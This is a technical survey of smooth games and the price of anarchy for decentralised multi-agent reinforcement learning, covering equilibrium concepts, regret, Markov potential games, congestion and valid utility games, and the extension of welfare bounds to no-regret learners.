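# Smooth games and the price of anarchy in decentralised multi-agent reinforcement learning

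## Games, equilibria, regret and Markov games

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In the decentralised case, each agent adjusts its behaviour based on its own observations and rewards, without a central controller or messages between agents. The usual standard of success is an equilibrium, a game theory term for a combination of behaviours in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

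Equilibria can differ greatly in quality, and convergence proofs usually do not distinguish between them. For example, *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) proves that agents with a limited view of their environment can learn an approximate equilibrium. This limits how much any one agent could still gain by deviating, but it does not guarantee that the agents earn much. *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (2023) describes this as a common drawback in the field, because the guarantees cover only some equilibrium, and performance can be arbitrarily poor even when every agent has the same goal. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) makes the same criticism.

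The price of anarchy measures how much worse a game's worst equilibrium is than the best outcome anyone could impose on the players. In smooth games, one inequality on the payoffs bounds this loss for every equilibrium. Since 2019, several papers have extended the idea to games with many states.

### Equilibria in a one-shot game

A normal-form game consists of a set of players and, for each player i, a set of strategies and a payoff function uᵢ. All players choose once, at the same time, and each payoff depends on everyone's choice. The symbol s denotes the joint choice, and s₋ᵢ denotes the choices of everyone except player i. In the example below, each cell lists player 1's payoff first and player 2's second.

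| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) used a game of this form to introduce the problem of equilibrium selection among learning agents. The players have identical interests, and both prefer (A, A).

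A pure Nash equilibrium is a joint choice s in which no player can do better by switching alone: uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative a. Here (A, A) is an equilibrium, and (B, B) is too, because a player who switches alone to A lowers their payoff from 1 to 0.

In a mixed Nash equilibrium, each player randomises independently, and no player can raise its expected payoff by changing its own probabilities. In the game's only equilibrium where both players randomise between A and B, each plays A with probability 1/4. Against such an opponent, the expected payoff is 3 × 1/4 from A and 1 × 3/4 from B. Both equal 3/4, which is less than the payoff at (B, B).

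In a correlated equilibrium, players need not randomise independently. A mediator draws a joint choice from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying any recommendation it might receive. For example, a fair coin toss between (A, A) and (B, B) is a correlated equilibrium with an expected payoff of 2 for each player, and the players could not produce this distribution by randomising independently.

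A coarse correlated equilibrium asks for less still. The player must decide whether to deviate before it hears its recommendation, and the only deviation on offer is one fixed strategy. A distribution σ over joint choices is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every fixed strategy a,

E[uᵢ(s)] ≥ E[uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ)], with s drawn from σ.

With two strategies per player, A and B, every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. Committing to A in advance changes a player's action only when the recommendation is B, so it is the same deviation as disobeying B. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives a larger game that separates the two concepts. Four players each pick one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5, and each player's cost is the number of players on its resource. Take the uniform distribution over outcomes in which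 the occupied resources are {0, 2, 4} or {1, 3, 5}, with two players on one resource and one on each of the others. Every player's expected cost is 3/2, and committing to any fixed resource also gives an expected cost of 3/2, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to pick resource 2 knows that resource 3 is empty and can reduce its expected cost to 1 by moving there.

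The four sets are therefore nested: every pure Nash equilibrium is a mixed one, every mixed one is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated one. Equilibria are easier to find in the larger sets. A game may have no pure equilibrium. Mixed equilibria always exist in finite games but are intractable to compute in general, while, as Roughgarden notes, simple learning procedures lead to the two largest sets. However, the largest set contains some strange equilibria. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) construct coarse correlated equilibria in which the players use only strictly dominated strategies, meaning strategies that do worse than some alternative whatever the others do.

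### Welfare, the price of anarchy and the price of stability

Welfare, written W(s), measures how good an outcome is for the group. It is the sum of all players' payoffs unless a paper defines it differently. The price of anarchy is the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by the largest possible welfare. In the table the optimum is 6 and (B, B) yields 2, so the price of anarchy over pure equilibria is 1/3. Including mixed equilibria lowers it to 1/4, since the randomising equilibrium has welfare 1.5. No coarse correlated equilibrium in this game has welfare below 1.5, so including those as well leaves the ratio at 1/4. In general, enlarging the set of equilibria can lower the ratio but cannot raise it, so a price of anarchy is hard to interpret without knowing which equilibria it covers.

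The ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero even when the players have a common interest. If the payoff of 1 is reduced to 0.01, (B, B) is still an equilibrium, but its welfare is only 1/300 of the optimum.

The price of anarchy comes from Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), *Worst-case Equilibria*, who asked how much a network loses when its users act selfishly. They called it the coordination ratio; the journal version, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), *Worst-case equilibria*, uses the name price of anarchy. Their players send traffic over parallel links, and the social cost is the expected load on the busiest link rather than a sum. Suppose two players each have one unit of traffic and there are two identical links. If both choose a link by a coin toss, neither can gain by doing otherwise. The busiest link then carries two units half of the time and one unit otherwise, which averages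 3/2, against an optimum of 1. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that 3/2 is also the worst possible ratio for two identical links, with any number of players.

This example uses costs, so the price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the minimum cost. This ratio is at least 1 and larger values are worse, whereas with payoffs the ratio lies between 0 and 1 and smaller values are worse. Work on traffic usually uses the cost form. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) uses it and adds a "price of learning", which replaces the cost of the worst equilibrium with the cost of the agents' current policies, whether or not they are in equilibrium.

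The price of stability compares the *best* equilibrium with the optimum. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, gives an example in which the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily larger than the price of stability. Suppose k players want to connect the same two points and can use either of two edges, one costing 1 and the other costing k, with the users of an edge splitting its cost equally. If everyone uses the expensive edge, each pays 1, and a player who moves alone to the cheap edge also pays 1. This is therefore an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is k. Everyone using the cheap edge is also an equilibrium, and it is optimal, so the price of stability is 1. Anshelevich and colleagues argue that the price of stability is the right measure when a protocol designer can propose a solution that the players then accept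 or reject. Independent learners have no such designer, so the price of anarchy is the relevant measure unless something in the learning process favours good equilibria.

Both measures are ratios, so adding a constant to every payoff can change them even though it leaves the players' incentives the same. If we add 10 to every payoff in the table, a learner that responds to payoff differences behaves exactly as before, but the price of anarchy over pure equilibria rises from 1/3 to 22/26, or about 0.85. Piliouras and colleagues make this objection using traffic games. They allow cost formulas with negative coefficients, keep every actual cost positive, and show that the ratio can then grow without limit although the learning dynamics stay the same. A price of anarchy is therefore informative only where zero payoff or zero cost has a real meaning.

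### Regret

Players who repeat a game many times need not compute an equilibrium. They can simply try to do well given what the others have done, and external regret measures how far they fall short. If sᵗ is the joint choice in round t, the regret of player i after T rounds is

Regᵢ(T) = maxₐ Σₜ uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢᵗ) − Σₜ uᵢ(sᵗ),

where both sums run over the T rounds. The first term is what the best single fixed strategy would have earned against the same choices of the others, and the second is what the player did earn. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret, Regᵢ(T)/T, tends to zero (or below). Efficient algorithms achieve this against any opponents, with regret that grows no faster than the square root of T.

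The link to equilibrium takes one line of algebra. Let σ be the distribution that picks one of the T rounds uniformly at random and returns the joint choice made in it. Dividing the formula by T gives

Regᵢ(T)/T = maxₐ E[uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ)] − E[uᵢ(s)], with s drawn from σ.

The right-hand side is the most that player i could gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. If every player's average regret is at most ε, then σ is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of ε. So when all players are no-regret learners, the empirical distribution of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

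It approaches the set but need not settle on any point in it. Roughgarden observes that players who cycle forever through the outcomes of the six-resource example have zero regret. Low regret also does not imply high welfare. Two players who choose (B, B) in every round of the table game have zero regret, because B is the best fixed strategy against an opponent who always plays B.

### Markov games and independent learners

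Unlike the games so far, a Markov game has a state that can change from step to step. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games, also called stochastic games, in 1953. At each step, every agent sees the current state and picks an action. The state and the joint action determine each agent's reward for that step, called the stage reward, and the probabilities of the next state. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps H. Some papers instead let play continue forever and discount later rewards by a factor γ < 1 per step. A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, and a Markov game with one state and one step is a normal-form game.

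A policy πᵢ gives, for each state (and each step, in the episodic version), the probabilities with which agent i chooses its actions. The value of a joint policy π to agent i is the expected total of its stage rewards over the episode:

Vᵢ(π) = E[rᵢ,₁ + rᵢ,₂ + … + rᵢ,H], when all agents follow π.

The earlier definitions carry over if we treat whole policies as strategies and values as payoffs. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its value by switching to another policy, and welfare is the sum of the agents' values. But the payoff table becomes huge, because even one agent with two actions, ten states and ten steps has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies.

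In a team game all agents receive the same reward, so every policy that is optimal for the team is an equilibrium. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) shows with a small example that an equilibrium need not be optimal for the team.

A Markov potential game is more general. It has one function Φ of the joint policy that records every agent's gain from changing its own policy:

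Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, every starting state and all policies. A team game satisfies this with the common value as Φ. The condition is about values and not stage rewards, which has some odd consequences. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, built Markov games in which every state, taken alone, is a potential game although the whole is not, because actions also influence where the agents go next. They also built Markov potential games that contain states where the agents' rewards are directly opposed.

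A joint policy that maximises Φ is always a Nash equilibrium, since no agent can increase Φ by acting alone, but it need not maximise welfare. For example, the prisoner's dilemma is a potential game with a single state, and its potential is highest at mutual defection.

An independent learner is an agent that updates its policy from its own observations, actions and rewards, without communication or a central controller. Claus and Boutilier coined the term for agents that run single-agent Q-learning (a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value) and ignore the other agents. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) lists other names for the same setting, including individual, decentralised and agnostic learning. In that paper's version, each agent sees the state but never the others' actions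 or rewards, and may not know that the others exist.

Such an agent treats everyone else as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this is correct only while the others hold their policies fixed. Once they learn too, the agent's environment changes, and the convergence theorems of single-agent learning no longer apply. A potential restores much of what is lost. Leonardos and colleagues proved that agents in a Markov potential game reach an approximate Nash equilibrium when each independently follows the gradient of its own value. They also note that different equilibria may give an agent different values, and Mao and colleagues left open how decentralised learners could efficiently find the best one.

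The word "smooth" has two unrelated meanings in these papers. In optimisation, a function F is L-smooth if its gradient is Lipschitz, meaning ‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. Leonardos and colleagues use this property of the potential to show that gradient steps of a suitable size make progress. A smooth game is one whose payoffs satisfy the inequality behind the welfare bound, which does not involve gradients. Mao and colleagues use the word in both senses. The table game with payoffs 3 and 0.01 shows that smoothness in the first sense does not imply a good welfare bound. Its common payoff is a polynomial in the players' probabilities and has Lipschitz gradients, but no welfare bound that covers all its equilibria can guarantee more than 1/300 of the optimum.

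## The smoothness inequality and the bound it gives in one-shot games

An equilibrium condition alone contains no information about the optimum, so it cannot bound welfare. Roughgarden connects the two by considering each player's unilateral switch to their part of an optimal outcome, and assuming a lower bound on the sum of the players' payoffs from these switches.

### The definition and the proof

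A game with payoffs is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two joint choices s and s⋆,

Σᵢ uᵢ(sᵢ⋆, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λ W(s⋆) − μ W(s).

In the applications, s⋆ is an optimal outcome. The left-hand side is the sum, over all players, of the payoff each would get if it alone switched from its strategy in s to its strategy in s⋆.

If no player's payoff depended on the others, the recorded payoffs would add up to exactly W(s⋆), and the inequality would hold with λ = 1 and μ = 0. Usually they add up to less, because the other players' current actions interfere, or because a player's part of the optimum is only valuable once the others play theirs. The inequality limits this loss by requiring the sum to be at least λ times W(s⋆) minus μ times the current welfare.

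Now let s be a pure Nash equilibrium and s⋆ an optimal outcome. Then

1. W(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s), by the definition of welfare;
2. Σᵢ uᵢ(s) ≥ Σᵢ uᵢ(sᵢ⋆, s₋ᵢ), because no player gains by switching alone;
3. Σᵢ uᵢ(sᵢ⋆, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λ W(s⋆) − μ W(s), by smoothness.

Together these give W(s) ≥ λ W(s⋆) − μ W(s), and moving the last term to the left gives (1 + μ) W(s) ≥ λ W(s⋆). As long as μ > −1, we can divide:

W(s) ≥ λ/(1+μ) × W(s⋆).

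For costs, the inequalities point the other way. If Cᵢ(s) is player i's cost and C(s) is the total, the game is (λ, μ)-smooth if

Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ⋆, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ C(s⋆) + μ C(s), with λ > 0 and μ < 1.

At an equilibrium, C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ⋆, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ C(s⋆) + μ C(s). Subtracting μ C(s) and dividing by 1 − μ shows that the equilibrium costs at most λ/(1−μ) times the optimum.

Step 2 of the proof applies the equilibrium condition only once per player, to a single switch. The smoothness definition requires the inequality to hold for every s, although the proof only needs it at equilibria, as Roughgarden pointed out in a 2016 lecture. This stronger requirement lets the same bound cover coarse correlated equilibria and no-regret learners.

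Roughgarden also notes two ways to weaken the definition without losing the bound. The inequality need only hold for one optimal s⋆ and every s, and welfare can exceed the sum of payoffs, since step 1 then becomes W(s) ≥ Σᵢ uᵢ(s) and the rest of the argument still holds. A smooth game may have no pure equilibrium, in which case the argument above is vacuously true and the bound matters for mixed equilibria and the larger equilibrium sets.

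### A covering game and valid utility games

Two sites, x and y, are each worth 1 if an agent covers them. Agent 1 can cover x or y. Agent 2 can cover x or do nothing. Welfare is the total value of the covered sites. Each agent receives its marginal contribution, which is the welfare with its action minus the welfare if it did nothing. The best outcome is (y, x), with welfare 2. The table shows whether the smoothness inequality holds for λ = μ = 1, where the right-hand side is 2 − W(s).

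| Joint choice s | Payoffs | W(s) | Agent 1's payoff after switching to y | Agent 2's payoff after switching to x | Sum | 2 − W(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x, nothing) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (x, x) | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (y, nothing) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (y, x) | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The sum is never below the value in the last column, so every pure equilibrium has welfare at least 1/(1+1) = 1/2 of the optimum. The equilibrium (x, nothing) meets this bound exactly, with welfare 1 out of a possible 2. Agent 1 earns 1 and would also earn 1 at y, while agent 2 earns nothing and would add nothing by covering x again, so neither gains by moving. Agent 1 occupies the only site where agent 2 could be useful, but agent 1's payoff does not reflect this.

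The game is a valid utility game, a class that Vetta (2002) introduced in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*. Each strategy is a set of elements, such as places where a firm could build, and welfare is a function V of all the elements that anyone has chosen. V is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns, so adding elements to a set raises V by no more than adding them to any of its subsets. Each player's payoff must be at least the player's marginal contribution to welfare, and the payoffs must add up to no more than the welfare.

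If V also never falls when elements are added, every such game is (1, 1)-smooth. To see why, start with everything the players chose in s, which has value W(s), and add s₁⋆, then s₂⋆, and so on. The final set contains all of s⋆, so its value is at least W(s⋆), and the additions together raised the value by at least W(s⋆) − W(s). Now compare one of these additions with a lone switch. A player who switches to sᵢ⋆ adds those elements to what the others chose in s, and this set is no larger than the one the running total had reached. By diminishing returns the switch contributes at least as much as the addition did, and the player's payoff is at least its contribution. Summing over the players gives

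Σᵢ uᵢ(sᵢ⋆, s₋ᵢ) ≥ W(s⋆) − W(s).

So the bound of 1/2 holds for the whole class, and the covering game shows that no larger fraction would. Vetta proved the bound before anyone had defined smoothness. Piliouras and colleagues point out that researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning use the marginal contribution as a reward, under the name wonderful life utility, to align each agent's reward with a common goal. Even when the marginal contributions are computed perfectly, agents with this reward can reach an equilibrium that has only half of the optimal welfare, as in the covering game.

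The pair (1, 1) also appears in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which studies ranking technologies and derives the pair from a condition on the rankings called stochastic consistency.

### Congestion games with affine costs

In a congestion game, each player picks a set of resources, for example the roads on a route, and the cost of a resource depends on how many players use it. With affine costs, each of the x users of resource e pays aₑx + bₑ, where aₑ and bₑ are not negative. The bound for these games rests on an inequality about whole numbers:

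y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z² for all integers y, z ≥ 0.

The inequality is obvious for y = 0. For y = 1 it rearranges to (z − 1)(z − 2) ≥ 0, which holds for every integer z but fails between 1 and 2. At z = 1.5, the left side of the original inequality is 2.5 and the right side is about 2.42. For y ≥ 2 the inequality holds for all real z, because the quadratic z² − 3yz + 5y² − 3y has discriminant 12y − 11y², which is negative.

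Suppose z players use resource e in outcome s and y players use it in s⋆. When players switch to their parts of s⋆ one at a time, y of these switches involve e, and each switcher finds at most z + 1 users there, including itself. The resource therefore adds at most (aₑ(z + 1) + bₑ)y to the sum of switching costs. By the integer inequality, this is at most

(5/3)(aₑy + bₑ)y + (1/3)(aₑz + bₑ)z.

The first bracket times y is the resource's total cost under s⋆, and the second bracket times z is its total cost under s. Summing over all resources gives Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ⋆, s₋ᵢ) ≤ (5/3) C(s⋆) + (1/3) C(s). The game is therefore (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so an equilibrium costs at most (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2 times the optimum.

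A game with players 0, 1, 2 and resources u₀, u₁, u₂, v₀, v₁, v₂ reaches this ratio. The cost of a resource to each of its users is the number of players using it. Player i can choose the small set {uᵢ, vᵢ} or the large set {uᵢ₊₁, vᵢ₊₁, vᵢ₊₂}, with indices taken modulo 3. If all players choose their small sets, no resource is shared and each player's cost is 2. If all choose their large sets, each u has one user and each v has two, so each player's cost is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A player who switches alone to its small set joins one other user on uᵢ and two on vᵢ, so its cost is still 2 + 3 = 5. No player gains by switching, so the large sets form an equilibrium with a total cost of 15, compared with an optimum of 6.

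The match between the upper bound and the example holds more generally. Roughgarden proved that, for any set of nonnegative, nondecreasing cost functions, the largest price of anarchy over pure equilibria, taken over all congestion games with those costs, equals the smallest λ/(1−μ) that a smoothness proof can give for them.

His argument builds the bad example out of the best proof. For a cost function c, the resource-by-resource inequality is

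c(z + 1)y ≤ λ c(y)y + μ c(z)z.

Each choice of c, y and z rules out part of the (λ, μ) plane, on one side of a straight line. The pair with the smallest ratio generally lies where two such lines cross. For c(x) = x they are λ + μ = 2 (from y = z = 1) and λ + 4μ = 3 (from y = 1, z = 2), and they cross at λ = 5/3, μ = 1/3. Each line then supplies a ring of resources with the corresponding numbers of users. In the three-player game, the u's have one user at the bad equilibrium and one at the optimum, while the v's have two and one. Roughgarden weights the two rings so that every player is exactly indifferent, which makes each inequality in the proof an equality. (In degenerate cases, a limiting argument replaces the crossing point.)

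So a proof that used more of the equilibrium conditions could not improve the worst-case bound for congestion games. The worst case is also the same for pure, mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. With polynomial costs of degree d, the worst-case ratio grows exponentially in d but does not depend on the number of players. If each player is negligibly small, as in models of road traffic, the "+1" disappears from the inequality. Affine costs then allow λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, which gives a ratio of 4/3.

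### One game and a class of games

A tight bound for a class of games can be far too loose for a particular game in it. In an affine congestion game with two players, for example, a player who switches meets at most one other user on any resource, so its cost there is at most twice what it would be alone. This makes every such game (2, 0)-smooth, with a ratio of at most 2 instead of 5/2. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, confirmed that 2 is the exact worst case for two players.

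A small change to the covering game can make the general bound for valid utility games loose. If the value of site y rises from 1 to 1.1, agent 1 prefers y whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 then covers x. The only equilibrium is now the optimum, so the price of anarchy jumps from 1/2 to 1, while the general bound stays at 1/2. Fitting the parameters to this one game gives a bound of exactly 1, since λ = 1/11 and μ = −10/11 satisfy the inequality with s⋆ fixed at the optimum. But finding these parameters requires checking every outcome, which defeats much of the purpose of using a smoothness bound in a large game.

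The jump happens because the bad equilibrium depended on ties. At (x, nothing), agent 1 was indifferent between x and y, and agent 2 between x and nothing. In *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) proved that in any congestion game that attains the worst-case ratio, with or without tolls, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium action and its optimal one. They use a stability margin S to measure how far an equilibrium is from such ties. S is the total extra cost of switching one at a time to the optimal actions, divided by the equilibrium's cost. Without tolls, including S in step 2 of the smoothness proof improves the bound to λ/(1 + S − μ). For affine costs, a margin of 1/2 lowers the bound from 5/2 to 10/7. Hill and colleagues also use linear programming to get bounds that cover tolls and are strictly tighter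 than the earlier smoothness-based bound for some margins.

Ties matter more directly for learning agents. Suppose both agents in the original covering game experiment a little around (x, nothing). Once agent 2 sometimes covers x, agent 1 earns more at y, and once agent 1 sometimes covers y, agent 2 earns more at x. These changes reinforce each other, so the agents drift away from the bad equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues proved a similar result for the pure equilibria that make the congestion bounds tight. These equilibria are saddle points of the game's potential, and natural learning dynamics reach them only from a measure-zero set of starting points. A tight smoothness bound may therefore describe outcomes that learners almost never reach. But this does not hold for every bad equilibrium. In the coordination table of the previous section, (B, B) is strict, so a little experimentation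 does not move the players away from it.

Nor can one simply ignore the fragile equilibria. Real learners stop at approximate equilibria, where each player earns at least 1 − ε times what any switch would bring, and Roughgarden's argument still gives a welfare bound there:

W(s) ≥ (1 − ε)λ / (1 + (1 − ε)μ) × W(s⋆).

If site y is worth 1.1, the outcome (x, nothing) is no longer an equilibrium, but it is an approximate one with ε = 1/11, since agent 1 earns 1 but could earn 1.1 at y. Its welfare is 1/2.1 = 10/21 of the optimum, which is exactly what the formula gives for λ = μ = 1 and ε = 1/11. An agent that cannot tell 1 from 1.1 in its noisy rewards may well stay at x, in which case the class-wide bound was the right one to use.

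### What no choice of λ and μ can prove

Smoothness proofs cannot establish every true welfare bound. Roughgarden notes that the worst ratio for pure equilibria is exactly 4/3 in networks of parallel links with affine costs, where every player picks one link from the same set. But a smoothness bound would also apply to mixed equilibria, some of which have a higher ratio. If each player's cost is the number of players on its link, the coin-toss equilibrium on two links from the previous section has an expected total cost of 3 against an optimum of 2, so no smoothness proof can give a bound below 3/2. The known proofs of 4/3 rely on additional properties of pure equilibria, such as the fact that they minimise a potential function.

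The method may fail to give any bound in network formation games, where players build links and everyone's cost is infinite if the network is disconnected. If one player switches to its part of the optimal network while the others keep their current links, the resulting network may be disconnected. The left-hand side of the inequality can therefore be infinite, in which case no finite λ and μ satisfy it. Useful bounds for pure equilibria still exist, but their proofs consider switches that depend on what the other players are doing, which a smoothness proof does not allow.

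Nadav and Roughgarden (2010), in *The Limits of Smoothness*, worked out exactly which outcomes a smoothness bound covers. They consider distributions σ over joint choices that satisfy the single condition

E[C(s)] ≤ E[Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ⋆, s₋ᵢ)], with s drawn from σ,

and call them average coarse correlated equilibria. The condition is weaker than coarse correlated equilibrium in two ways. It considers only the switch to sᵢ⋆ and no other fixed strategy, and it adds up the players, so one player may have a reason to switch as long as another would lose at least as much by switching.

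Finding the costliest such distribution is a linear program. Its dual asks for the smallest p for which some q > 0 satisfies

p C(s⋆) + q (C(s) − Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ⋆, s₋ᵢ)) ≥ C(s) for every s.

Substituting p = λ/(1−μ) and q = 1/(1−μ) and multiplying through by 1 − μ turns this into the smoothness inequality. By linear programming duality, the best smoothness bound for a game equals the cost ratio of its worst average coarse correlated equilibrium, so the bound can exceed the cost ratio of every actual equilibrium of the game.

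A game with two strategies each shows what can go wrong. The entries are costs, player 1's first.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |

Player 1 always saves 1 by choosing A, and player 2 then prefers A as well. So (A, A) is the only equilibrium, even among coarse correlated ones, and it is optimal, with a total cost of 2. At (B, B) the total cost is 4. Player 1 would save 1 by switching to A, while player 2 would lose 1 by switching. These changes cancel, so (B, B) is an average coarse correlated equilibrium. No smoothness proof can therefore give a bound below 2 for this game, although its true ratio is 1.

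Nadav and Roughgarden address this by replacing the common multiplier q with a separate weight for each player. In this example, weights of 4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2 satisfy the dual inequality with p = 1, which proves the exact ratio. In general, separate weights give the exact worst case over distributions from which no player gains by committing to its part of s⋆. The improvement over ordinary smoothness can be arbitrarily large, but there is none in symmetric games, where all players have the same strategies and costs.

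### When welfare is not the sum of payoffs

Designers of multi-agent systems often choose the agents' rewards, and these need not add up to the welfare the designer cares about. Suppose each agent in the original covering game receives twice its marginal contribution. Incentives and equilibria are unchanged, but at (y, x) the payoffs now add up to 4 while welfare is 2. The smoothness proof therefore fails, because its first step requires W(s) ≥ Σᵢ uᵢ(s).

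Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden's generalised smoothness solves this by using only differences in payoffs. A game is (λ, μ)-generalised smooth if, for all s and s⋆,

Σᵢ uᵢ(sᵢ⋆, s₋ᵢ) − Σᵢ uᵢ(s) + W(s) ≥ λ W(s⋆) − μ W(s).

At an equilibrium the first sum is no larger than the second, so the left-hand side is at most W(s). This gives W(s) ≥ λ W(s⋆) − μ W(s) and the same bound λ/(1+μ) as before, without assuming anything about how payoffs relate to welfare. If payoffs add up to welfare, the new definition reduces to the old one. In the covering game with doubled payoffs, the left-hand side at (x, nothing) is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, which equals 2λ − μ for λ = μ = 1. The inequality also holds at the other three outcomes with s⋆ at the optimum, so the bound of 1/2 holds again.

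The corresponding problem with costs arises when a road operator charges tolls that count as costs for the drivers but not for the system. The drivers' costs then add up to more than the system cost, and the ordinary method still gives a valid bound, but a looser one than necessary. Chandan and colleagues explain why in a shorter paper of the same title and year. If the summed costs are always at least γ times the system cost, with γ > 1, the usual chain of inequalities proves a ratio of λ/(γ−μ), which is smaller than λ/(1−μ). With rebates, the sum can fall below the system cost, and then the ordinary method does not apply.

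Generalised smoothness gives the exact worst-case ratio for the class of resource games in which the system cost and the individual costs depend only on how many players use each resource. Chandan and colleagues compute this ratio with a linear program in two unknowns, whose size grows with the square of the number of players, and they prove the analogous result for payoffs. A second linear program finds the payoff rule with the best worst-case guarantee, so the bound can also be used to design games, but only those with this resource structure.

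Generalised smoothness partly answers the objection that adding a constant to the payoffs changes the price of anarchy. If the welfare function is held fixed, the best generalised bound stays the same when we add a constant to any player's payoff or multiply all payoffs by a common factor. Generalised smoothness does not help when welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs and there is no agreed way to compare the players' units. Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten does not change that player's preferences, but it changes the sum, the optimum and the smoothness parameters. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, therefore replace the sum with a weighted product of payoffs, known as Nash welfare, and use a multiplicative version of the inequality. Their bounds do not depend on each player's choice of units and also extend to coarse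 correlated equilibria.

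## From equilibria to learners: regret, average welfare and speed

The proof in the previous section uses the equilibrium condition only once per player, to rule out a gain from switching to sᵢ⋆. A learner with low regret satisfies nearly the same condition on average over many rounds. The welfare bound therefore also applies to learners that never reach an equilibrium.

### The extension theorem

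Suppose the players repeat a (λ, μ)-smooth game with payoffs for T rounds, and let sᵗ be their joint choice in round t. Write

δᵢᵗ = uᵢ(sᵢ⋆, s₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(sᵗ)

for what player i would have gained in round t by playing its part of the optimum instead. At an equilibrium no δᵢᵗ is positive, but while the players are still learning some of them can be. Adding up over the players and applying smoothness gives

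W(sᵗ) = Σᵢ uᵢ(sᵢ⋆, s₋ᵢᵗ) − Σᵢ δᵢᵗ ≥ λ W(s⋆) − μ W(sᵗ) − Σᵢ δᵢᵗ,

and solving for W(sᵗ) gives a bound for each single round:

W(sᵗ) ≥ λ/(1+μ) × W(s⋆) − Σᵢ δᵢᵗ/(1+μ).

Now average over the T rounds. For each player, the sum of δᵢᵗ over all rounds is the difference between what the fixed strategy sᵢ⋆ would have earned and what the player did earn. Regret makes the same comparison with the best fixed strategy, so this sum is at most Regᵢ(T). Therefore

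(1/T) Σₜ W(sᵗ) ≥ λ/(1+μ) × W(s⋆) − Σᵢ Regᵢ(T) / ((1+μ)T).

If all players are no-regret learners, the last term vanishes as T grows, so long-run average welfare is at least the smoothness bound. This holds whichever no-regret algorithms the players use, even if they use different ones. Roughgarden proved the result for costs and called it an extension theorem. The version above, with the regret written out, comes from *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues, 2015).

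The covering game of the previous section shows the size of the error term. Suppose both agents use Hedge, a standard no-regret algorithm that plays each strategy with probability proportional to exp(η × the strategy's total payoff so far), where η is a learning rate. With d strategies, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a suitable η, Hedge has regret at most √(T ln d / 2). For two strategies and 10,000 rounds this is about 59. The game has λ = μ = 1 and an optimum of 2, so expected average welfare is at least

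1/2 × 2 − (59 + 59)/(2 × 10,000) ≈ 0.994.

The worst equilibrium has welfare 1, so after 10,000 rounds the guarantee for the learners is within 0.6% of the guarantee for equilibria.

The same argument covers the larger equilibrium sets. Let σ be a coarse correlated equilibrium, and replace the average over rounds with the expectation over s drawn from σ:

E[W(s)] = Σᵢ E[uᵢ(s)] ≥ Σᵢ E[uᵢ(sᵢ⋆, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ λ W(s⋆) − μ E[W(s)].

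The first inequality applies the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium once per player. The definition covers a deviation to sᵢ⋆ because sᵢ⋆ does not depend on the draw, so player i could have committed to it in advance. The bound holds for every coarse correlated equilibrium, and therefore for mixed and correlated equilibria, which are special cases.

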